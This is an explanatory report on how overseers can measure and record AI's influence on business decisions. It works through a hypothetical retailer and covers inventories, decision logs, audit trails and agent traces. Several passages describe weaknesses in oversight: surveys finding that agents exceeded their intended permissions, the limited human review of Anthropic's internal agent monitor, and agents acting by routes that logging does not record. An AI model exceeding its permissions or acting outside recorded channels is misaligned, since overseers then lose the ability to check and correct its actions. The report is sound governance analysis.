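# Making the influence of AI on business decisions visible to overseers

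## How AI comes to influence a business decision unseen

Businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, set or suggest prices, score applicants for credit and answer customers. In this report, an "overseer" is anyone with some right to check how a company makes decisions, including managers, boards, internal and outside auditors, regulators and courts. Making the influence of AI visible to overseers means giving them evidence of which decisions an AI system changed, and by how much. That evidence is often missing even in companies with tidy records, because companies mostly record who approved a decision and seldom record what that person would have done without the software.

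An AI-taken decision takes effect without a person approving it, as when a shop's chat system grants a customer's refund request and the money goes out. In an AI-shaped decision, a person or a fixed rule formally decides, but an AI output such as a score, forecast, ranking or pre-filled figure has changed the result. The OECD's definition of an AI system covers both, since it lists predictions and recommendations alongside decisions as possible outputs. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, refers to the same definition. Statutes define "automated" decisions in their own ways, which may not match these categories.

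Decisions that AI shapes seem to be more common than decisions that AI takes, at least in British finance. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey that asked firms about agents, meaning AI systems, usually with a language model at the core, that choose and carry out a series of steps with tools. Of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% used agents to support decisions and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share of firms where AI takes decisions is probably higher than 2%, because 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and those actions can take effect without anyone approving them. Most of these agents do office work or write code, though, and no more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades,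 start payments or approve outcomes for customers, including plans for the coming year. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### One approved price

A hypothetical retailer uses three AI systems. A demand forecaster estimates how many units of each product the shops will sell next week. A price recommender uses that forecast, stock levels and competitors' prices to propose a price. A customer-service agent answers complaints and can issue refunds and vouchers.

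A manager has to price a jar of coffee that costs the retailer 6.00. On her own, she would charge 10.00 and the shops would sell 1,000 jars that week. The recommender proposes 10.40. She sees nothing wrong with that price and approves it, and the shops sell 960 jars.

| | Without the recommendation | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10.00 | 10.40 | +0.40 |
| Jars sold | 1,000 | 960 | −40 |
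| Revenue | 10,000 | 9,984 | −16 |
| Cost of the jars | 6,000 | 5,760 | −240 |
| Profit | 4,000 | 4,224 | +224 |

From here on, influence means the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome that would have occurred without the AI output. The recommender's influence is 0.40 on the price, 224 on profit and −16 on revenue, so a finance director who watched only revenue would hardly notice a change. Anyone who opens the file afterwards finds the manager's name, a time and a price, and correctly concludes that a person decided, but does not learn that the recommender raised profit by 224.

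The column headed "without the recommendation" holds the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise, which nobody ever observes for a single case. The example assumes the 10.00, but a real company has to estimate it, and the measured influence depends heavily on the estimate. Suppose the manager had already noticed a competitor's price rise and would have charged 10.20, selling 980 jars for a profit of 4,116. The recommender's influence then shrinks to 0.20 on the price and 108 on the profit. If she would have chosen 10.40 by herself, the influence is zero, yet the file is identical in all these cases.

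An override (a person's change to an AI recommendation, or rejection of it) is no more reliable a guide. If the manager thinks the recommended price of 10.40 is too high and cuts it to 10.20, an overseer counting overrides will record this as a human decision against the AI. But the manager would have charged 10.00 without seeing the recommendation, so it still raised her price by 0.20.

Pazdera (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint in *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that corporate governance has always assumed that people can trace a decision to particular individuals with formal authority, and that this assumption weakens when data, models, incentives and human judgment produce the result together. Managers lean on the model's output, technical staff treat ethical questions as technical ones, and boards often lack the knowledge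 to check either. His argument is conceptual, without measurements. The jar of coffee is in one way a milder case, since an overseer can trace the decision to the manager, but doing so doesn't show what the software did.

### Who can stop the output

Regulators have mostly focused on human control of AI. On 25 May 2026, IOSCO issued a toolkit for supervisors of firms that use AI in capital markets. The toolkit covers everything from older machine learning to agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) notes that it is non-binding. A law-firm summary on Mondaq describes the toolkit's four levels of human involvement, which also apply easily to a shop.

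| Level | When the AI output takes effect | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | The system cannot act alone; a person uses the output or ignores it | A buyer reads the demand forecast and writes her own order |
| Human in the loop | Only if a person approves | The manager approves 10.40 |
| Human on the loop | Unless a person disapproves | The new price goes live at six in the morning if nobody blocks it |
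| Human out of the loop | With no human involvement | The customer-service agent grants small refunds |

Decisions are at most AI-shaped when a human is in control or in the loop, and AI-taken when the human is out of the loop. Decisions made with a human on the loop also count as AI-taken, because the AI's output takes effect if the human says nothing, which isn't the same as approving it.

The levels classify who can stop an output, not how much influence the AI has, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the retailer changes one setting so that recommended prices go live automatically unless the manager steps in. The jar still costs 10.40, 960 still sell, and the recommender's influence on profit is still 224, although the decision has gone from AI-shaped to AI-taken. Similarly, the customer-service agent acts without any human involvement, but it has no influence on refunds if it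 grants exactly those the old rulebook would have granted. The AI has far more influence on the orders of a buyer who copies its forecast into them every week, even though she has full control.

IOSCO also uses more than the levels to judge risk. Its toolkit lists human oversight as one factor, alongside the complexity of the system and the harm an error could do to clients or markets. IOSCO also warns that human overseers may rely too much on the systems they watch. Finding out how often people accept recommendations without scrutiny requires experiments.

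### Where the influence hides

A manager who approves a recommendation knows that she has seen one, but AI output often enters earlier, in a forecast or score that someone else's decision takes as given. The retailer's recommender proposed 10.40 partly because the forecaster predicted a strong week. Suppose it would have proposed 10.10 if it had used last year's sales instead, and that 990 jars would sell at that price for a profit of 4,059. Then 165 of the 224 difference in profit is due to the forecaster, a system the manager never dealt with. Her screen shows the forecast as one of several inputs and doesn't label it as AI output. A fixed rule can also hide the AI's influence. If the warehouse always orders 110% of forecast sales, staff will describe the ordering as a plain formula, even though the forecast comes from an AI system.

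Even a careful definition of pricing AI can leave out systems that influence prices only indirectly. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject as the use of programs to automate the setting of prices, and a footnote excludes algorithms with only an indirect influence. This is reasonable for a study of pricing, but a company that listed its pricing AI the same way could omit a forecasting system whose figures a manager consults before she sets a price by hand. The boundary is also blurry in practice. One of the paper's opening examples is the tool Airbnb introduced in 2013 to help hosts set prices, where the host may well make the final choice.

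AI can also influence a decision by setting the default. The manager's screen opens with 10.40 already in the price field, and she has 300 other products to clear before noon. If the software stores only final prices, overseers can't tell from the records whether she worked out 10.40 herself or left the default unchanged. Defaults can also influence customers. If an AI agent offers a voucher first and mentions a cash refund only when someone asks, more customers will choose the voucher, and the retailer will record each voucher as the customer's choice.

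AI can also influence a business unseen by making many small decisions. A price rise of 0.05 on one item is too small for anyone to query, but across two million items a month it brings in 100,000 if sales hold up. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *Your AI is already setting prices*, describe a fashion platform whose AI made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need about 47 hours to check one day's prices. They argue that each decision in such a system is defensible, and that companies rarely audit the cumulative effect nearly as often as the system makes decisions. The platform's margins rose 8% in 21 days, but three months later its sales were down 40%.

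That story should carry limited weight. Two of the people who tell it work for a private equity firm, and the third advises chief executives on pricing. They don't name the company or give a comparison with similar products that kept their old prices, so a bad season or a new competitor could account for some of the 40%. Their point about frequency doesn't depend on the story. Spann and colleagues report on a chain of 225 gift shops in zoos, aquariums and museums that used to change its prices twice a year, because printing tags and deciding on prices took so much labour. Electronic shelf labels let the chain set prices automatically. The old process was a nuisance, but it meant that somebody had to think about the prices twice a year.

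AI's influence can also become harder to see over time. A system drifts when its behaviour or accuracy changes after the company has approved it, either because it keeps learning or because the world no longer matches the data it learned from. Candelon and colleagues give the example of a pricing agent that learns that one group of clients will accept a 15% premium. The agent keeps applying and extending this lesson until someone changes its objective, and no single decision is odd enough to trigger a review. Drift also gradually removes the baseline for judging the AI's influence. After two years of recommended prices, the retailer's sales history reflects those prices, the forecaster learns from that history, and the manager may no longer have a clear idea of what she would have charged.

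Few companies seem to watch for this closely. Only 19% of 300 banking leaders reported real-time monitoring for model drift, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). The software companies SAS and Microsoft took part in the research, and SAS at least has an interest in banks feeling behind on governance. Real-time monitoring is also a demanding standard, and a bank that checks its models every month would not meet it. A survey by British regulators, who have less commercial interest in the results, also found limited monitoring. DIGIT reports that only around half of the full-survey firms had ongoing monitoring, and around half had periodic reviews.

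Lastly, the AI may come inside a product that the company bought. The organisation that supplies an AI system is the provider, and the one that uses it in its own operations, like our retailer, is the deployer. If the provider updates the retailer's recommender overnight, the manager may unknowingly approve prices on Tuesday from a different system than on Monday. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they classed as highly material. Firms knew much less about these systems than about their own. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, and 24% did so for third-party systems. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts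 for highly material third-party systems.

These are firms' descriptions of themselves, and the firms that took part may differ from the rest of the sector. The descriptions also can't include AI that a firm doesn't know it has, such as a "suggested order" button added by an update to its stock software.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority advises businesses that they remain responsible for what an AI agent does even when they use a third-party supplier. The FCA takes the same position with financial firms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the regulator also expects these firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have. A firm that has only a contract and a vendor's assurance may find that hard to show.

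### Logging, attribution and auditing

Three activities produce evidence of AI's influence on a decision, and people often confuse them. The first, logging, records what happened. A decision log is a record, made at the time of the decision, of its inputs, the system version, the output, any human action and the result. For the jar of coffee, it would contain the forecast, the recommender's version number, the proposed price of 10.40, the manager's approval and the 960 sales. If the company links such logs to records of who approved, changed or waived what in the system over its life, it has an audit trail. A good log would show the upstream forecast, the untouched default and the overnight update. It would not contain the price of 10.00, because nobody charged it.

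Attribution identifies what difference the AI made by assigning an outcome, or a share of one, to a system, component, input or person. Two examples are the findings that the recommender added 224 to profit and that 165 of the 224 came through the forecaster. Both require an estimate of the counterfactual. The retailer might get one by turning the recommender off in some randomly chosen shops and comparing the results. Asking the manager what she would have charged is easier, but by then she has seen the 10.40, which may influence her answer.

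Auditing assesses whether what happened was acceptable, which requires a standard such as a law, a contract or a company policy. Candelon and colleagues suggest that companies write down in advance which variables a pricing agent may use, how far prices may vary between groups of customers and when a person must approve a change. Suppose the retailer has promised not to raise the price of any staple by more than 3% in a month, and last month the coffee cost 10.00. It now costs 10.40, which is 4% more, so an auditor can establish the breach from the price records alone, without knowing that an AI system was involved. The auditor would also need attribution to find out whether the recommender caused the breach or the manager would have broken the promise without it.

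## Inventories, surveys and companies' own measures of AI use

Overseers can detect a broken price promise from price records alone, but logging and attribution need more preparation. Someone has to switch on logging in a particular system and decide which system to turn off in the randomly chosen shops. Both tasks depend on a list of the AI systems the company uses, usually called an AI inventory, or an agent register if it covers only agents.

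Suppose an employee in the retailer's fresh-food team builds a small agent that checks stock every evening and marks down products close to their expiry date. The agent runs under her user account, so the price file shows her name against every markdown. The people who would store the agent's inputs and version don't know it exists, so nobody does. Internal auditors choose which AI systems to examine from the inventory, so they can't pick this one. Unknown agents can escape controls too, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026). The Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, points out that many companies let agents work freely within limits and step in only for risky actions, which fails if nobody has set limits for the agent.

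### What an entry holds

Registers differ between companies, but an entry that helps an overseer would look roughly like this one for the price recommender.

| Field | Example entry | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of pricing, by name | Question someone who can switch the system off |
| Purpose | Propose shelf prices for packaged food | Compare it with how staff now use the system |
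| Decisions touched | Shelf prices, and through them orders and promotions | Know where to look for influence |
| Data | Demand forecast, stock levels, competitors' prices | Trace the price back to the forecaster |
| Supplier | An outside software firm, with the version number | Notice an overnight update |
| Permissions | Can fill in the price field but cannot publish a price | Tell AI-shaped decisions from AI-taken ones |
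| End date | Renew or switch off by 31 March | Find systems that have outlived their use |

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that creating an agent should trigger a check of its owner, purpose and permissions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, go further and want the owner to be a person, not a committee or a job title. They write mainly about the companies that build the most advanced AI, but they apply the same questions to any company that uses it. They also note that agents keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on, which is a good reason to have an end date. Companies seem to be worse at setting end dates than at the other fields. In the Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey of IT and security staff, 59% reported clear documentation of what their agents were for and 68% reviewed permissions,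 but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents.

The most important field for judging influence lists the decisions a system is involved in, and it is easy to leave out. Security teams have good reason to care about what a system can access and change, but these permissions can be a poor guide to its influence. A register that ranked systems by permissions would put the retailer's forecaster near the bottom because it can't change a price or pay anyone, despite its large effect on profit. The customer-service agent would rank near the top because it can pay out money, whether or not it changes any refunds.

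What agents do may also differ from what they are permitted to do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security company Zenity, found that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) that even an agent that stays within its permissions can cause trouble, because a series of individually authorised steps can add up to a result that nobody authorised.

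### Finding systems that nobody listed

A company can search its network records for traffic to known AI providers. This would catch an employee who pastes customer complaints into a public chatbot on an office laptop, but not one who does it on her own phone. It would also miss AI built into software the company buys if the vendor runs the model on its own servers.

Spending records show subscriptions, cloud bills and expense claims, but they miss free tools and AI features in products the company already pays for. The gap from those built-in features is probably large. When asked in the Alliance's survey where unknown agents turned up, 40% named online software with built-in automation and 51% named internal automation and scripting environments, the most common answer. Agents in those internal environments may not produce a separate bill either.

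Identity systems, which control who can log in to what, offer another way to search for AI agents, because software that acts on other software usually needs credentials. But Kurtz and Krawiecka cite ratios of more than 80 machine identities to every human one. Their count includes ordinary automated workflows and access keys as well as AI agents, so someone searching for agents has to sort through many accounts that have nothing to do with AI. An agent that uses a person's login, as the markdown agent does, won't appear among the machine accounts at all. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell AI agents' activity from people's.

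The company mostly has to ask suppliers about AI inside the products it buys. A questionnaire can cover which features use AI, what they produce and how the supplier announces updates, but the answers depend on how much the supplier knows and how candid it is. Any company's inventory also has limits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that failures can arise between the agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach. Even if the retailer registers its agent that negotiates with coffee wholesalers, it can't register the wholesalers' agents.

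All these methods are ways of finding software. An overseer interested in influence could instead start from a decision and work backwards, asking the manager where each number on her pricing screen came from. This is slow and practical only for a sample of important decisions, but it would reveal the forecaster even if everyone regarded it as an ordinary planning tool.

### The 82% survey

*Autonomous but Not Controlled* is also the source of the figure that 82% of organisations have found AI agents they didn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) discloses in its press release that Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance collected 418 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026 and did the analysis itself.

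Some descriptions of the 82% finding overstate it. The Alliance's article on shadow agents describes the 82% as organisations that, in the past year, discovered at least one "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT had not previously known about. The press release's headline says that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, but an agent is no longer unknown once someone has discovered it. Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* page describes the agents as "operating without governance oversight". People who call them "unapproved" also go beyond the survey, because a department head may have approved an agent without telling IT.

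The 82% figure is believable in its original wording, largely because a bank that found one forgotten script counts the same as one that found hundreds, though 41% of respondents reported finding unknown agents more than once. The true share of organisations with unlisted agents could be higher, since a company that never searches won't find any, or lower, if people worried about stray agents were more likely to answer the survey. An overseer can't use the figure to work out what proportion of a company's agents is missing from its register, or whether the missing agents changed any decisions.

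The Alliance emphasises that 68% of respondents were also highly confident in their visibility into agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half were highly confident and had also found an unknown agent. A team that has just found and listed a stray agent may have good reason to feel more confident, so the two answers conflict less than they seem to. "Visibility" also seems hard to measure with a survey question. According to a press release carried by AAP for another security company, Rubrik, two-thirds of organisations lack visibility into their agents, which is nearly the reverse of the Alliance's result. I would treat the 82% as decent evidence that unknown agents are common, but not use it for anything more exact.

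### What adoption surveys measure

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June for the McKinsey consultancy's report *The state of AI in 2026*. They weighted the answers by each country's contribution to global GDP. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share was 22%, little changed from a year earlier.

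These percentages are shares of respondents rather than companies, and each respondent judged whether "scaling" applied. The survey defined agents as systems that are built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots) and that plan and carry out several steps by themselves. An older demand-forecasting system like the retailer's wouldn't count, so a company could truthfully report having no agents even if AI influenced every price it set and every order it placed.

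The survey's question about earnings comes closer to measuring influence. On that question, 37% of respondents said AI had at least some effect on their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. But these answers are opinions, and few people know what their company would have earned without AI, which they would need to know to answer well.

There are some signs that such opinions are rough. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Forecasting is harder than describing the past, but the gap doesn't inspire much confidence in people's sense of AI's effects. The 92 respondents the researchers call "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and with significant value, were twice as likely as others to have defined processes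 for measuring what AI contributes. Companies that measure AI's effect may manage it better, or they may just be more likely to find an effect to report.

Respondents were much more positive about AI's effect on their own work. Of those surveyed, 80% said that AI had improved their productivity and 50% that it helped them make better decisions. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, interprets the gap between the 80% and the 37% as individual gains that companies have yet to turn into profit. Alternatively, some of the individual gains may be smaller than people think. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar doubt about a survey that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran on its staff's use of models. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and framing, and partly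 because its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

### AI companies' measures of their own reliance

In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs and relies less on what staff say about themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI had developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

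Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so collaboration still made up the largest share, at over 64%.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders can't repeat the ratings without access to the records. That may change, because Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

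Even if every rating is right, "leads" describes how people and Claude divide the work, not how much influence Claude has. Work can fit AL4 whether a supervisor checks every line or only glances at the result. The label also doesn't show who chose the task, whether anyone used the result, or what staff would have done without Claude. They might have produced the same thing a week later, or never have attempted it. The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret because the 26% depends on a single threshold. If many tasks sat just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude, or a slightly more generous reading of "most of a task", could have moved many of them above it. I still think the rise from under 1% to 26% reflects a real change in how Anthropic works, but it doesn't mean that Claude's contribution to the results grew 26-fold.

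OpenAI has published a figure on human intervention, which is part of what Anthropic's term "leads" leaves out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. Anthropic's figure is a share of all research work and OpenAI's is a share of successful tasks of a certain length, so the two aren't comparable. They don't conflict either, because a task could still count as led by AI if a person stepped in once to correct the agent. Like an override, an intervention shows that a person acted but not how much difference it made.

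Anthropic also released figures on the supervision of its agents. About 30,000 ran at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and an automated monitor checked all their actions before they took effect. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second automated system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a human. An overseer can learn far more from these figures than from a count of agents alone, including how little of the activity any person sees. But the figures cover only one platform, so an agent running elsewhere in the company wouldn't appear in them.

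Measures of activity can also rise much faster than results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. But people still had to review code, and The Decoder reports that this review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap more widely. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they estimate that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. A board that saw only the rise in coding activity would badly overestimate how much more software its company was releasing.

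## What decision logs record and how they are protected

An overseer can learn from the inventory that the retailer has a price recommender that affects shelf prices. To find out what the recommender did to the price of coffee on a particular Tuesday, she needs the decision log and some reason to believe that nobody has changed it since.

### One entry, field by field

A full entry for the 10.40 price might look like this.

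| Field | Entry for the jar of coffee | Question that nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Recommended at 06:10 on Tuesday 8 September 2026 | Did the recommendation come before or after the overnight update? |
| Item | Coffee, 500 g jar, all shops | Which price did this decision change, and where? |
| Inputs and sources | Cost 6.00 (purchasing system); stock 1,400 jars (warehouse, 06:00); competitor's price 10.50 (outside price tracker, Monday 18:00) | Did the recommender use wrong or stale figures? |
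| Forecast used | 1,020 jars at a price of 10.00, from forecaster version 7.2 | Did the price depend on a second AI system? |
| Model and prompt versions | Recommender 4.1; prompt 12 for the sentence of explanation on the screen | Did the same software produce Monday's prices and Tuesday's? |
| Options considered | 10.00, 10.20, 10.40 and 10.60, with predicted profits of 4,080, 4,200, 4,312 and 4,048 | Did the recommender pass over a cheaper price that was nearly as profitable? |
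| Recommendation | 10.40 | Did the manager follow the recommendation or change it? |
| Rule applied | Warn if the price rises more than 5% above last month's 10.00; the rise is 4%, so no warning | Why did no warning appear? |
| What the manager saw | 10.40 already in the price field; the forecast, without an AI label | Did she have to type a price, or only accept one? |
| What the manager did | Opened the page at 09:14:05 and approved at 09:14:11, unchanged, under her own login | Who approved the price, and how quickly? |
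| Final price | 10.40 on the shelf labels from Wednesday 9 September | Did customers pay the price she approved? |
| Later sales | 960 jars from 9 to 15 September, in a linked entry added on the 16th | How did the price turn out? |

The log has to store the figures themselves, because the tables they came from keep changing. If the entry only pointed to the warehouse's stock table, an auditor who followed the pointer in December would find December's stock. The log also has to record where each figure came from and when. The competitor's price was twelve hours old when the recommender used it, so a price cut on Monday night would explain a bad recommendation.

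Companies can easily forget to log the rule, since it sits in a settings file and rarely changes. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A model gives a payment a risk score of 0.72. The company only reviews payments that score 0.75 or more, so the payment goes through, and it turns out to be fraudulent. Investigators need both numbers to work out whether the model scored the payment badly or the company set the wrong threshold for that sort of payment. The retailer's software only warns about price rises above 5%, although the retailer promised a 3% limit on staples. If the log includes this rule, an auditor can see that the manager didn't ignore a warning.

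The fields about the manager are harder to interpret. A six-second review looks like a rubber stamp, but she may have already considered coffee prices on the way to work. A ten-minute review could mean careful thought or a phone call. Solozobov concedes that his framework can't tell a substantive human review from a ceremonial one using log data alone.

The profits in the list of options are the recommender's own predictions, so they are not a reliable measure of its influence. In this case, the predicted profit is 4,312 at 10.40 and 4,080 at 10.00, and the difference of 232 is close to the true influence of 224. But a recommender that overestimates sales at high prices will also overestimate its own contribution. The list also doesn't show which of the four prices the manager would have picked on her own. The retailer could record that by asking her, for a few products a day, to enter a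 price before the screen shows the recommended one.

### Approvals and waivers over the system's life

The entry shows that a 5% limit applied on 8 September, but not who chose 5% when the promise was 3%. An audit trail should record that. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sets out a detailed design for one, from the choice of training data through testing and release to monitoring and repairs. Most of the design would also suit a price recommender.

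The design records each human decision about the system as a separate entry. An approval authorises something, such as a new version or a wider release. A waiver allows a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or scope. An attestation is a person's statement that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each entry names the person who decided and gives the reason, the systems it applies to, any conditions and the supporting documents. Companies often leave this information in emails and tickets, where it is hard to match with technical changes.

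The retailer's trail might contain these entries.

| Date | Type of event | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Approval | The head of pricing approves recommender 4.0 for packaged food, with a warning above 3% |
| 20 July | Waiver | She allows rises of up to 5% on coffee until 31 August, because wholesale prices have jumped |
| 20 July | Settings change | An engineer changes the warning limit for coffee from 3% to 5% |
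| 8 September | New version | The supplier installs recommender 4.1 at 01:30 |

An auditor who reads the trail alongside the coffee entry can find two problems. The waiver ran out on 31 August, but nobody changed the limit back, so the software gave no warning about a 4% rise on 8 September. Also, nobody approved version 4.1. If the trail held only technical events, the auditor would see neither problem, because a 5% limit and a new version number are both normal.

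Ojewale and colleagues divide the logging system into three layers. The capture layer consists of emitters, small pieces of code attached to existing tools that send a record of each event. One emitter might report each training run and another each change of settings, while staff enter approvals and waivers through a short form. The storage layer adds these records to a single file or database in which nobody is supposed to edit or delete anything. The third layer lets auditors check that the records are intact, filter them by system or date, compare two versions and export entries. The system can also log those exports to show who looked at what.

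The layers work together only if all the systems that emit events use the same identifiers. If the training team calls the recommender "PR-4" and the shops call it "SmartPrice", an auditor who filters by one name will miss the events recorded under the other. Every event has these core fields: an event number, a time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, free-form details, and fields that protect against tampering. Particular industries can add stricter rules to this core, such as refusing to record a release as complete without prior approval.

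The paper's evidence is a small open-source Python library, which shows that developers can add such a trail to common tools with little code. Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research how auditors would use the trails and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. They also accept that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. The auditor knows that version 4.1 arrived seven and a half hours before the manager approved the price of 10.40, but can't tell from the trail whether version 4.0 would have recommended the same price.

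### Which systems leave good records

Some systems produce much of this evidence by running, and others produce very little. Solozobov, an independent researcher, sorts the evidence into six groups of fields and rates how well four types of system fill them. "Full" means the system produces the evidence by design, without extra logging. "Part" means the company has to add logging or other tools. "Opaque" means the evidence exists inside the system but nobody can get it out, and "none" means the design makes the evidence unrecoverable.

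| Group of fields | Rule engine | Model plus rules | Model plus human reviewer | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context: the data and circumstances of the decision | Full | Part | Part | Part |
| Logic: the rules or model that produced the result | Full | Full | Full | Opaque |
| Boundary: thresholds and links to other systems | Full | Full | Part | None |
| Quality: signs of how reliable the decision was | Full | Part | Part | Opaque |
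| Overrides: when a person or other authority stepped in | Full | Full | Part | None |
| Timing: order of events and protection against tampering | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| **Share of groups rated full** | **0.83** | **0.50** | **0.17** | **0.00** |

A rule engine does well because its logic consists of rules that anyone can read. It falls short only on timing, because tamper protection always needs extra work. A model combined with rules does better than a model with a human reviewer. Solozobov attributes this to the structured record a rule leaves of why it sent a case for review, whereas reviewers step in at their own discretion. The retailer's recommender has features of both arrangements, since it has a warning rule and a manager.

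A company whose system scores 0.17 can do much better by paying for extra logging, because the other five groups are all partly fillable. When Solozobov gives half credit for partly fillable groups, the scores become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17, in the same order. The zero for agents applies only to systems in which one agent splits up a task and delegates the pieces to others. He excludes a single agent with a narrow, fixed set of tools, which could describe the retailer's customer-service agent.

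All 24 ratings come from one author's analysis of how such systems work in principle. He didn't measure any company's logs and leaves empirical validation to future work. Some of the worst ratings may be too harsh by his own definitions. He rates override records for agents as unrecoverable "regardless of instrumentation", but later argues that better traces between agents would make them partly fillable. The ranking is plausible, but there is little reason to rely on the decimals.

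### Traces for agents

A log of the customer-service agent's final answers would leave out most of what it did. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) argue in *Agent-Native Applications* that the behaviour worth governing includes intermediate steps such as tool calls, data access, handovers to other agents and requests for human review. A trace records these steps and the links between them.

| Step | Started by | Who acted | What happened |
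|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's message | Service agent 2.3 | Reads the complaint and plans what to do |
| 2 | Step 1 | Service agent 2.3 | Calls the order tool and finds two jars at 10.40 |
| 3 | Step 1 | Service agent 2.3 | Hands the claim to the fraud-check agent |
| 4 | Step 3 | Fraud-check agent 1.8 | Calls the scoring tool and gets a low risk score |
| 5 | Step 1 | Service agent 2.3 | Calls the payment tool and refunds 20.80 |

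The links in the second column connect the records into a trace. Without them, an auditor looking at thousands of risk scores and refunds from the same minute could not tell which score belonged to which refund. Each step should also name the agent, its version, and the person or agent it was acting for. If the fraud-check agent ran under an employee's login, as the fresh-food team's markdown agent does, step 4 would look like the employee's work.

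Records of handovers between agents need extra fields, and Solozobov wants each one to include the task, its limits and what the receiving agent had authority to do. Ordinary technical logs record effects, such as a payment of 20.80, but usually leave out why the agent was entitled to make it. Even a good trace can leave out work done outside the company. If the fraud-check agent belonged to an outside supplier, the retailer could log what it sent and what came back, but it couldn't force the supplier to reveal the steps in between.

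Which software writes the trace also matters. Luo and Leon-Garcia route the agents' interactions through a separate layer that enforces the rules and produces the audit events, so the record doesn't depend on an agent's own account. Their prototype demonstrates some of these mechanisms. Such a layer records only what passes through it, so an agent with another route to the payment system could still act without being recorded. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, describes a simpler pattern in which code wrapped around each action makes one entry before the action starts, another when it finishes and a different one if it fails. If the payment tool crashed halfway, the first entry would still show that the agent had tried to pay. Yu observes that current agent frameworks apply logging inconsistently.

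Companies could combine traces more easily if every supplier used the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for technical records about software, is developing such names for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (a "span" is one step in a trace) covers creating agents, calling them and using tools. It includes fields for the conversation and for the agent's name, identifier and version. It also has separate fields for the model the company requested and the model that answered, which could help an overseer notice a supplier's unannounced update.

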